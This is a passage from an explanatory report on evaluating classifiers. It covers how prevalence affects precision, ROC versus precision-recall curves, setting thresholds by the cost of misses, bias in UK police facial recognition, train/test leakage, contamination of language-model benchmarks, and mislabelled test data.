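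An overall rate can also hide differences in how often each group is wrongly flagged. Eight of the 10 people falsely flagged were black, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025). The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to show either that the system is biased or that it is fair. In Mansfield's test, false positives were significantly more common for black volunteers at thresholds of 0.58 and below, which is a reason to watch any change in the threshold closely. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, adds that the Met does not disclose the true cost of deployments. Without that figure, a city can't compare the system with other ways of finding wanted people.

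### Testing at the prevalence expected in the field

Evaluators can build a test set with the same prevalence of targets as the field, then compare the results with the model's live performance. Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*, did this for a service they run. Its classifier searches radar images from the Sentinel-1 satellites for internal solitary waves, which travel beneath the sea surface and leave bands of rougher and smoother water above them. The team aims for high precision because the experts who check the detections have little time. It accepts any recall of at least 80% because a missed wave matters little when the satellite images the same places every 12 days.

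The team had trained its old model on equal numbers of images with and without waves, a ratio it chose before anyone knew how common waves were. Waves turned out to appear in about 5% of images. The old model's precision was 79.4% on balanced data but only 19.2% on the images that experts had checked. Recall was 96% on both. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cut false positives from 26,472 to 6,193, but precision rose only to 46.4% and recall fell to 81.8%.

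For the new model, the team set aside 30,740 images, 1,537 of them with waves, to match the expected 5%. They chose the threshold on other data, wrote the scoring program in advance and ran the model on the sealed images once. It found 1,271 waves, missed 266 and raised 100 false alarms. After the model went into service, the team measured it again on images that experts checked between 22 July and 28 August 2026. The three sets of results were:

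| New model | Prevalence | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | 82.7% | 99.6% |
| Sealed test at the expected prevalence | 5% | 82.7% | 92.7% |
| Live images checked by experts | 18.6% | 66.9% | 79.4% |

The formula accounts for the difference between the first two rows. A precision of 99.6% and a recall of 82.7% at equal class sizes imply a false positive rate of 0.827 × 0.004 / 0.996, or about 0.33%. At 5% prevalence, the formula then gives a precision of 92.9%, which differs from 92.7% because of rounding. Pinelo and colleagues obtained the balanced figure by reweighting results to equal class sizes, not by running a separate test, so the agreement confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence about precision in the field.

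Waves made up 18.6% of the live images that the experts checked, so precision would have risen to about 98% if recall and the false positive rate had stayed the same. Instead it fell to 79.4%. The counts imply that the model raised false alarms on about 4% of the checked images without waves, compared with 0.34% in the sealed test.

Some of that increase may come from the experts' queue, which favours images the model scores highly. The wave-free images in it are therefore probably more confusing than most, and 4% is probably too high for the archive as a whole. Pinelo and colleagues expect the queue to overstate precision, however, because experts see too many of the model's most confident detections. The decline is still probably not just an effect of the queue. In an earlier check on 11,843 images that experts had reviewed after the team froze the test data, the false positive rate had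 already risen to 1.0% and precision at 5% prevalence had fallen to 81.0%.

The team shifted the training data towards 5% waves to reduce the original mismatch, but precision did not improve and may have fallen slightly. Adjusting the scores for prevalence doesn't help either if recall has to stay at 80%, because the adjustment leaves the images in the same order and the same ones end up above the threshold. Training on a wider variety of wave-free images helped, as did a larger network and a different way of combining features from across an image.

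### When recall and the false positive rate change

The formula corrects for a change in the mix of positives and negatives. It assumes that the positives and negatives in the field resemble those in the test, so that *r* and *f* stay the same. The Sentinel-1 service shows that this assumption can fail badly within weeks. When targets are rare, a small rise in *f* can lower precision more than a larger fall in *r*. If the launcher classifier's recall fell from 90% to 80% in the field, its precision would fall from 8.3% to 7.4%. If its false positive rate rose from 1% to 2%, perhaps because the new area has more fuel trucks, its precision would fall to 4.3%.

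The prevalence is usually an estimate too. The 5% in the Sentinel-1 study comes from images that experts had reviewed, not from a random sample of the archive. With the recall (*r*) and false positive rate (*f*) from the sealed test, precision would be 83% if the true prevalence were 2%, and 96% if it were 10%. If an evaluator reports such a range along with *r* and *f*, a unit in a different area can work out its own precision.

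A better estimate requires people to check some cases that the model did not flag. For this reason, Pinelo and colleagues recommend adding some randomness to the review queue. This should work for them, because about 9 in every 1,000 images that the model did not flag in the sealed test contained a wave. In the launcher example, only 10 of the 98,911 unflagged tiles contain a launcher, so analysts who checked 1,000 of them a day would find one about every ten days, after more than 300 hours of work. For targets that rare, it makes more sense to copy Mansfield's volunteers and park mock launchers in known places.

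## Choosing the threshold and comparing models

A unit that gets more false alarms than its analysts can check can raise the threshold instead of replacing the classifier, but it will then miss any launchers that score between the old threshold and the new one. Whoever chooses the threshold is deciding how many false alarms to accept to find one more launcher.

Suppose the unit raises the invented launcher classifier's threshold until the false positive rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and recall falls from 90% to 70% as a result. On the day's imagery used earlier, with 100,000 tiles and a launcher in 100 of them, the two settings compare as follows:

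| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 90 | 70 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 41.2% |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

### ROC and precision-recall curves

Evaluators can plot the results at every possible threshold, instead of just two, with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows recall on the vertical axis and the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. To draw it, they sort the test tiles from the highest score to the lowest, start in the bottom left corner of the plot and go down the list. Each launcher moves the line up by one divided by the number of launchers, and each empty tile moves it right by one divided by the number of empty tiles.

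In an invented test with eight tiles, the order from highest score to lowest is empty, launcher, launcher, empty, launcher, empty, empty, empty. The line goes right by 1/5, up by 2/3, right by 1/5, up by 1/3 and then right to the corner. The area under it, usually written AUROC, is 0.73. This is also the share of launcher-and-empty pairs in which the launcher scores higher, here 11 out of 15. Random scores would give an area of about 0.5, and ranking every launcher above every empty tile would give 1.

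The precision-recall curve uses the same sorted list but plots precision against recall. Precision is 1/2 at the first launcher, 2/3 at the second and 3/5 at the third. Evaluators usually approximate the area under this curve (AUPRC) with the average precision, which is 0.59 here. Random scores would give an area close to the prevalence, so an AUPRC of 0.4 would be barely better than chance on these eight tiles but very good where one tile in a thousand contains a launcher.

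Changing only the mix of launchers and empty tiles moves the precision-recall curve but not the ROC curve. At the stricter threshold, the invented classifier's precision would be 99.9% in a balanced test and 41.2% in the field, though its point on the ROC curve would be the same in both.

### Which curve suits rare targets

On an ROC plot, false positive rates of 0.1% and 1% both lie almost on the left edge, although they differ by 899 false alarms a day. Joining the invented classifier's two points to each other and to the corners with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.95. A reader could easily take that for an excellent detector, although fewer than one alert in ten is correct at the looser threshold. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) make this argument for rare positives in general in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They blame an "intuitive but wrong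 interpretation of specificity", which is one minus the false positive rate. A specificity of 99% sounds reassuring even where most alerts are false.

Many researchers have since turned this into a general rule that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute this rule in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They searched more than 1.5 million papers with the help of a language model, and found that authors often stated the rule without a citation or cited papers that do not argue for it.

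Their mathematical argument starts from the score *s* of a randomly chosen positive. If FPR(*s*) is the false positive rate with the threshold at *s*, A(*s*) is the share of all cases that score above *s*, and *p* is the prevalence, then:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(*s*)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *p*) × average of [FPR(*s*) / A(*s*)]

Prevalence is the same for two models evaluated on the same test set, so the difference that matters is the division by A(*s*). A(*s*) is small at high thresholds because few cases score above them, so false alarms with high scores count for more in AUPRC.

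In the eight-tile example, an empty tile ranks just above a launcher in two places, at the top of the list and in the middle. Swapping either pair raises AUROC from 0.73 to 0.80. But swapping the top pair raises AUPRC from 0.59 to 0.76, while swapping the middle pair raises it only to 0.64.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUPRC and AUROC should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the targets are. AUPRC suits a task where false alarms do more harm than misses. Where a miss is much worse, the main concern is launchers with low scores, and moving those up the ranking improves AUPRC the least. They favour AUROC when nobody yet knows how the model will be used, because they see no reason then to value one correction above another.

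They also found that choosing models by AUPRC can be unfair to groups with fewer positives. They simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, repeatedly shuffled the scores slightly, and kept the best of 15 versions. When they chose by AUPRC, ranking improved in the group with more positives and got worse in the other. When they chose by AUROC, it improved in both. Four real datasets showed the same pattern where prevalence differed more between groups, but results were mixed where it was similar. A military equivalent might be a model that improves in the desert, where launchers are common, but not in the forest, where they are rare.

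The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly address what people conclude from a plot, and a precision-recall plot drawn at the field prevalence shows a commander what share of alerts will be wrong. McDermott and colleagues address the use of a single number to rank models, and on that question their proof that rarity alone doesn't favour AUPRC seems decisive. Once a unit knows roughly where it will set the threshold, the area under either curve is not a good reason to choose a model, because it includes thresholds the unit will never use.

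AUROC is still useful for finding out why a model has got worse. Pinelo and colleagues report that the AUROC of the Sentinel-1 wave detector was 0.993 in the sealed test and 0.933 on the live images. Neither the threshold nor a change in prevalence alone could cause that drop, so they conclude that the model was separating waves from other images less well. The selection of images for expert review may explain part of the drop.

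### The price of a miss

The choice between the two launcher thresholds depends on how much worse a missed launcher is than a false alarm. If one miss is as bad as *m* false alarms, the day's errors are equivalent to 10*m* + 999 false alarms at the looser threshold and 30*m* + 100 at the stricter one. These are equal when 20*m* = 899, or *m* ≈ 45, so the looser threshold is better if a miss is worse than about 45 false alarms. At two minutes each, 45 false alarms take up 90 minutes of an analyst's time, which many commanders would accept to find one more launcher.

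The same arithmetic works for choosing between models. The other invented classifier, with 99% recall and a 10% false positive rate, would find nine more launchers a day than this one does at the looser threshold, but it would also raise 8,991 more false alarms. That is 999 more false alarms for each additional launcher, so the unit should prefer the other classifier only if missing a launcher is worse than raising 999 false alarms.

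F1 gives a different answer, because it more than triples when the unit moves to the stricter threshold. Its formula, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), implies how many extra false alarms would cancel the gain from finding one more launcher. At the stricter threshold, F1 would stay the same if the model found 20 more launchers but raised 57 more false alarms, which is fewer than three per launcher. In general, the number is 2/F1 − 1, or about 3 at the stricter threshold and 12 at the looser one. Anyone who picks the threshold with the highest F1 accepts this tradeoff, probably without knowing it, even though it depends on how well the model already performs and not on how much damage a launcher can do.

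The Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between the model's decisions and the true answers, uses all four counts in the confusion matrix, but it doesn't solve this problem. It rises from 0.27 to 0.54 when the unit moves to the stricter threshold, no matter how serious a miss is.

How much a miss matters can also change while the model stays the same. Pinelo and colleagues began with a low threshold because they had few confirmed waves, and each one they missed was a lost training example. Once they had thousands, the experts' time was scarcer than examples, so they raised the threshold.

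### A limit on reviews

The break-even figure of 45 applies only if somebody opens every alert. Suppose the analysts can open 400 a day, somewhat more than in the earlier sections. At the stricter threshold, they open all 170 alerts and see the 70 launchers among them. The looser threshold produces 1,089 alerts. If the analysts open these in random order, they get through 37% and see about 33 launchers. The stricter threshold would then be better, however serious a miss is.

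Reviewing the alerts in order of score removes the looser threshold's disadvantage. The analysts start with the 170 tiles that score above the stricter threshold, so they see the same 70 launchers and have 230 reviews left for the next tiles on the list. The 919 tiles between the two thresholds contain 20 launchers. Even if the order within that range were random, the analysts would find about five more, for a total of 75. But this works only if the software can score the whole day's imagery before the analysts begin. If they have to answer each alert within minutes, the unit has to use the threshold to keep the queue short.

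A unit that can review only 400 tiles can compare two models fairly by counting the launchers among each model's 400 highest-scoring tiles. On the evidence so far, the invented classifier may not be good enough. The commander's target was to find 83% of the launchers, which leaves room for 317 false alarms in 400 reviews, or a false positive rate of about 0.32%. Evaluators should check whether any threshold between the two on the curve meets both the target and the review limit. If none does, the unit needs a better model, more analysts or a lower target.

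Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object to minimum recall requirements altogether. They argue that a reasonable-sounding requirement, such as finding at least 90% of cancers, leads to a threshold that depends on the prevalence and the false positive rate, and may bear no relation to the harm that each error does. This objection is strong against a round number but weaker against the commander's 83%, which comes from a mission target. He should still ask how many false alarms finding the last few launchers will add.

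### Setting a threshold from calibrated probabilities

If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the price of a miss leads directly to a threshold. For a tile with probability *t* of containing a launcher, staying silent has an expected cost of *tm*, and raising an alert has an expected cost of 1 − *t*. The two are equal at:

*t* = 1 / (1 + *m*)

With *m* = 45, the unit should open every tile with at least a 2.2% chance of containing a launcher. The counts are consistent with this, since 20 of the 919 tiles between the two thresholds (2.2%) contain one. A 50% threshold would make sense only if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, although analysts may find it strange to open tiles that are almost certainly empty.

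Scores calibrated on a balanced test set are not calibrated in the field. To correct a score, evaluators convert it to odds and multiply by the ratio of the field odds to the test odds. In a test where half the tiles contain launchers, a calibrated score of 0.83 means odds of about 4.9 to 1. Where launchers appear in one tile in a thousand, the odds fall to about 4.9 to 999, or a probability of 0.5%. The correction helps a unit set the threshold when prevalence changes, but it doesn't improve how well the classifier ranks tiles.

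Evaluators check calibration by grouping cases with similar predicted probabilities and plotting the share of real positives in each group. A summary number can hide errors in opposite directions, such as estimates that are too high for low-risk cases and too low for high-risk ones.

Van Calster and colleagues tested the ADNEX model, which estimates the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant and helps surgeons choose between a conservative operation and a more extensive one. Of the 894 women in the test, 434 had a malignant tumour. The AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model's probabilities implied. AUROC doesn't measure this kind of error. If somebody divided every probability by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but doctors who followed the model would advise even women at extremely high risk against the more extensive operation.

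### Expected cost and net benefit

Expected cost averages the cost of errors over all cases. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*, the expected cost per case, measured in false alarms, is:

expected cost = *mp*(1 − *r*) + *f*(1 − *p*)

The formula can also be applied to other conditions. If launchers became ten times rarer, the looser threshold would find only two more launchers a day than the stricter one, but would still produce about 900 more false alarms. The break-even point would rise from 45 to about 450 false alarms per additional launcher found.

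Medical researchers more often use net benefit, which counts correct alerts and subtracts false ones at a discount:

net benefit = TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Here *N* is the number of cases and *t* is the threshold probability, so *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1/*m*. For ADNEX, doctors often recommend a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. At that threshold, the model flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 benign ones. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.44.

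That number means little until we compare it with the net benefit of treating nobody, which is always 0, and of treating everybody. Giving all 894 women the extensive operation would have a net benefit of 0.43, so the model is only slightly better than treating everybody. It spares 296 women an unnecessary extensive operation but misses 20 malignant tumours. If missing one tumour is as bad as nine unnecessary operations, sparing those 296 women would justify missing about 33 tumours.

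A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, which is useful when people disagree about how serious a missed case is. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds for the ADNEX model from 5% to 40%, which correspond to accepting from 19 down to 1.5 unnecessary operations for each necessary one. The model had a higher net benefit than treating everybody or nobody across that range, so the clinicians could agree to use it without agreeing on a threshold.

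For the invented launcher classifier, we can multiply the net benefit by the number of tiles to express it in launchers a day:

| Price of a miss, in false alarms | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold | Alert on every tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 60 | −9,890 |
| 45 | 68 | 68 | −2,120 |
| 100 | 80 | 69 | −899 |
| 1,000 | 89 | 70 | 0.1 |

If a miss cost only 10 false alarms, the unit would be better off with no classifier than with the looser threshold.

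Net benefit and expected cost can lead to different thresholds when the model is poorly calibrated. If a missed case counts nine times as much as a false positive, evaluators who use net benefit set the threshold at 10%, which follows from that ratio. Those who use expected cost choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost in the data. For ADNEX this was 6%, probably because its risk estimates were too low for these women.

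Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures against two criteria. The first is whether a model with the correct probabilities would get the best expected score. The second is whether the measure either describes purely statistical performance or properly accounts for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures met both criteria, and only F1 met neither. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for positives and negatives separately.

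Their own data show why the first test matters. When they recalibrated ADNEX, the probabilities improved, but accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient all got worse at the 10% threshold. The recalibrated model found more malignant tumours but also led to more unnecessary operations. Someone who considers one missed tumour as bad as nine false alarms should want that trade-off.

Not everyone would accept the list. Van Calster and colleagues reject the view that AUROC is misleading when positives are rare, and they advise against AUPRC partly because it ignores true negatives. Saito and Rehmsmeier would give the precision-recall plot more weight. Van Calster and colleagues also wrote their guidance for medicine, and they concede that true negatives may be largely irrelevant in some other fields. Searching satellite images for launchers is arguably one of them, because correctly ignoring empty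 ground has little value. The case for reporting net benefit doesn't depend on this dispute, and it seems as strong for a launcher detector as for a cancer model.

### Face searches on the Police National Database

In 2024, British police raised the threshold on a national face-search system and soon lowered it again. Officers submit a picture of an unknown person, for example from CCTV, and the software searches about 19 million custody photographs for similar faces. Police run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

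The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software with pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnic group. Recall here is the share of searches for people in the database that returned the right person. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that returned somebody.

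| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate, all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for black women and 0.1% for white women. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but recall then differed between groups, at 98% for Asian, 91% for white and 87% for black volunteers.

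The table also shows that if half of all searches are for people in the database, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 adds almost no false matches. The next step, to 0.80, adds between one and two false matches for each additional correct match. The step to 0.75 adds about 21, and the step to 0.70 about 65. On these pictures, 0.85 looks like a good compromise, and the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups in false positives at that setting. But the real database is about 100 times larger, which creates many more chances of a false match, and CCTV pictures are often worse than the volunteers' photographs. The laboratory warns that the threshold may need adjusting for image quality.

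Wilding and Boffey, who saw internal documents, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces across the country, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned potential matches from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the change the following month. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later official inspection, instead places both the announcement of the increase and its reversal in November 2024.

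The police argued that the change had badly damaged operational effectiveness, and forces said that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit". The Home Office says that a trained user and an investigating officer check every potential match, and that police treat matches as intelligence, not evidence. It also says that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. It refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what the setting is. In the laboratory's test, however, recall reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where false positives differed most between groups.

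The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many genuine leads the police lost, because both figures are the share of searches that returned any potential match, right or wrong. Suppose only 15% of the people searched for were in the database, and the pictures were as good as the volunteers'. At a threshold of 0.90, about 14% of searches would return a match, all of them correct, and nearly all of the lost matches would have been false. If the pictures were much worse, genuine matches would have scored lower, and the police might have lost most of them. Biometric Update reports that the inspectors found a fall in both false positives and successful matches, but it doesn't give separate numbers.

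Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at the Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that wrong matches waste police resources. Big Brother Watch objects that the police still use settings more likely to misidentify women and Asian and black people. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

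The critics have the better argument on how the police made the decision. A drop in leads matters, but a false match harms the person whose photograph is in the database, and a count of leads doesn't measure that harm. The human checks reduce the risk but don't remove it. Some less experienced investigators didn't always understand that they had to corroborate a match, according to *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a summary of findings by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but the inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any.

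The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant differences between groups. Forces will still have to choose a threshold. To choose well, they would need to record how many matches at each score turn out to be right, but the inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to tell how effectively they were using the searches.

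## Building the test set and stating the uncertainty

People choose a model or a threshold using recall and false positive rates measured on a test set. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together make such scores a sound estimate of performance on new cases: the test data are independent of the model, the cases are drawn independently from the population the model will be used on, and there are enough of them. If the test cases were used to build the model, its score will usually be too high. If the test set is small or repetitive, the score could easily have been different with another sample.

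### Training, validation, test and independent test sets

Manual 5000.101 from the Department of Defense describes four datasets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Do the developers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model; never for judging operational performance | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and tuning its settings | Yes |
| Test | Finding the capabilities and limits of the finished model | Yes, shared with the testers |
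| Independent test | Judging operational performance | No |

The developers and testers share the test set so that both evaluate the model in the same way. The independent test set must have no instance in common with the other three datasets. It should represent real operations, allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and contain some cases unlike the training data. The operational testers withhold it from the developers, with help from a trusted agent whom the programme manager appoints.

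Developers who have the test images can raise the score without cheating or improving the classifier. If they try 30 versions and deliver the one that scores best on the shared test set, they have fitted their choice to those images. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), a research centre that advises the Pentagon, warns evaluators that test data are no longer unseen once a developer has received them, even if only to report a score. It suggests using a completely new test set next time, sending the developer unlabelled images and scoring the answers, or having the developer deliver the model so that the evaluator can run it. The last option is the safest, because a developer who receives unlabelled images could label them by hand.

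MIT Lincoln Laboratory also recommends asking developers to predict their model's score before the test. A large gap between the prediction and the result suggests that the model has learned quirks of the training data.

A test set could satisfy the manual's rule against common instances and still contain little that is new to the model. For example, two frames that a drone takes a second apart are different instances but almost the same picture. A stricter rule would prevent the same site, flight or vehicle from appearing in both the training and test data. Testers have grounds to ask for this separation because the manual requires test plans to explain how the training and validation data relate to the test data, including differences in where they came from.

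### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage happens when information about the test cases reaches the model during training. Suppose a satellite photographs the same launcher site 20 times, and somebody randomly assigns 14 of the images to the training set and 6 to the test set. The classifier can get those six right by recognising the bend in the access road. It will then miss launchers at other sites, but the test results will not show this.

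Kapoor and Narayanan documented leakage across many scientific fields in 2023, and recent studies measure how much it inflates scores. In *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, Shulman (2026) examined classifiers that identify drones from their radio signals. Researchers typically cut a few long recordings into many short segments and divide the segments at random between training and test sets. Shulman simulated this with artificial data, where even the best possible classifier would be right only about 65% of the time on a new recording. When he made each recording easier to recognise, without making the two classes easier to tell apart, accuracy on the random split rose from 63% to 100%, while accuracy on new recordings fell from 62% to 49%, about the same as guessing.

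This happens most easily with few recordings. Each segment in the simulation has 20 features, so even a simple linear classifier can memorise the right answers for 16 recordings, whatever those answers are.

Shulman found the same effect in DroneRF, a public dataset. When the classifier had to tell two models of drone apart, F1 was 0.74 with a random split but 0.46, no better than chance, when he held out whole recordings. For detecting whether a drone was present, AUROC fell only from 0.985 to 0.978. This is weak evidence that detection is less affected, because DroneRF has only one recording without a drone, and segments of it were still in both the training and test sets.

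Vehicle recognition is closer to the launcher problem. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, studied networks that identify vehicles in radar images. One network scored 99.1% on MSTAR, a standard set of images of ten military vehicles. When Shaya trained and tested it on images with the vehicle blacked out, leaving only a narrow border of ground, it still scored 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. A network first trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more, scoring 79.2% without the vehicle and the same 99.1% on the ordinary images.

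Shaya also used a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle, training the network on two simple scenes and testing it both on other images of those scenes and on three new ones:

| What the network sees | Same scenes as training | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Leakage accounts for only part of the fall from 96.8% to 22.8%, because the new scenes are also more cluttered. But hiding the background raised accuracy on the new scenes by 8 points, so what the network had learned about backgrounds was causing errors. Evaluators of the launcher classifier could run the same check with little effort by blacking out the launchers and retraining. If the retrained classifier could still tell the launcher tiles from the others, they would know that the test partly measures site recognition.

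Leakage inflates some models' scores more than others. Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, took 4,160 photographs of 172 pieces of rubbish. A random split put photographs of 155 of these objects in both the training and test sets, which overstated the accuracy of models trained from scratch by 15 to 19 percentage points. But the best model pretrained on a large general image collection had an F1 of 98.8% on objects it had never seen, so leakage could have added very little to its score. A team can tell how much leakage inflates its own model's score only by testing the model on objects that are not in the training set. Of the 30 earlier studies of waste images they reviewed, 20 had split individual images without grouping them, and another nine did not describe their split.

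In medicine, the equivalent mistake is to put data from the same patient in both the training and test sets. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites a study of tissue images in which this inflated results by up to 41 points. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traces 201 of the 1,600 test images in a popular collection of brain scans to individual patients. For 192 of the 201, the training set contained another image of the same patient. This count doesn't measure how much the overlap raised scores.

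### Splitting by place

Keeping whole recordings together is not always enough, because a vehicle may drive past the same place twice. Kang (2026), in *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability*, investigated whether a farm vehicle that already has a colour camera also needs a near-infrared one. The dataset keeps each driving sequence on one side of the split, but different sequences revisit the same fields. With that split, near-infrared seemed better than colour at finding the edges of rice paddies. Kang then used GPS tracks to group sequences that came within 11 metres of each other, and kept each group on one side. The advantage disappeared, so a farmer who trusted the original split might have bought a camera that adds nothing.

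Two widely used driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, have the same weakness. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that their training and test sets include the same locations, and that mapping systems perform significantly worse when the locations don't overlap.

Software can also cut satellite tiles so that each overlaps its neighbour, in which case a test tile next to a training tile contains some of the same pixels. *A PyTorch Library for Hyperspectral Image Models* (2026) reports how often this happens in 24 aerial and satellite scenes, even when training and test tiles come from separate regions. In the median scene, 23.5% of the validation and test tiles shared pixels with a training tile, and in the worst scene 81.6% did. Discarding every tile in a strip along the boundary between the regions solves this problem.

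For the launcher classifier, the evaluators should give every tile a site number before anyone divides the data, then assign whole sites to training or testing. This leaves less data for training, since a site in the test set can't contribute any training images.

### When the benchmark is in the training data

Developers train large language models on huge quantities of internet text, which may include the tests that others use to evaluate the models. Researchers call this benchmark contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct check on four public models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, word for word and with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming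 test, with their reference solutions, including a spelling mistake in one problem.

When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This adjustment is harsh because a model might have answered some leaked questions correctly without having seen them. But the check misses questions that a model has memorised but doesn't write out in full, so a low count of leaked questions doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the test.

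*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately contaminated a model. Training on 15,000 clean examples gave an average score of 42.5% across six benchmarks. Replacing some of those examples with three copies of the benchmarks raised the average to 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples gave 61.2%, so contamination raised the score by more than half as much as using 80 times as much clean data did.

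*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares 47 public models' results on original and reworded questions, and concludes that contamination mostly raises scores without changing the models' ranking. ERNIE would be a rare exception. As with ImageNet, the scores may help a buyer choose between suppliers but not check whether a model meets a pass mark. A public benchmark is therefore a poor independent test set, including for image models. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) examined seven popular image datasets and found images shared between the training and test splits of every one.

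### Wrong labels

The examples so far have assumed that the ground truth is correct. When targets are rare, even a tiny share of wrong labels can badly distort measured recall. Take the day's imagery from the earlier example, with 100 launchers and 99,900 empty tiles. If annotators wrongly label 0.1% of the empty tiles as launchers, there are about as many false launcher labels as real launchers. The invented classifier finds 90 of the real launchers and raises an alert on about one of the mislabelled tiles. Its measured recall is therefore 91 / 200, or about 45%, although its true recall is 90%. In the balanced test, with 1,000 tiles of each kind, the same error rate would produce one false label and barely change measured recall.

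Wrong labels can also flatter a model. Suppose instead that the annotators mistook 100 fuel trucks for launchers, and the classifier, having learned from the same annotators, raised an alert on every one:

| Labels | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 90% | 8.3% |
| 100 random empty tiles labelled as launchers | 45.5% | 8.4% |
| 100 of the classifier's false alarms labelled as launchers | 95% | 17.4% |

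Evaluators looking for wrong labels should check every tile labelled as a launcher, plus every alert on a tile labelled as empty. They often check only the cases where the model and the label disagree, which would reveal most of the random errors but none of the fuel trucks, because the annotators and the classifier agree on those. With the random errors, the fuller check comes to about 1,200 tiles, or 40 hours at two minutes each, compared with more than 3,000 hours for the whole day's imagery. The checkers should also have something better than the original image, such as a sharper photograph or a report from the ground, because otherwise they may well repeat the annotators' mistakes.

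OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how many errors can remain after careful checking. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automated tests determine whether the change is correct, so the tests serve as the labels. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

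For the audit, OpenAI chose 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include.

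The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. It selected them because a model kept failing them, so one would expect to find tests that reject good answers among them. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. It also wasn't designed to find tests that accept wrong answers, since a model would tend to pass those.

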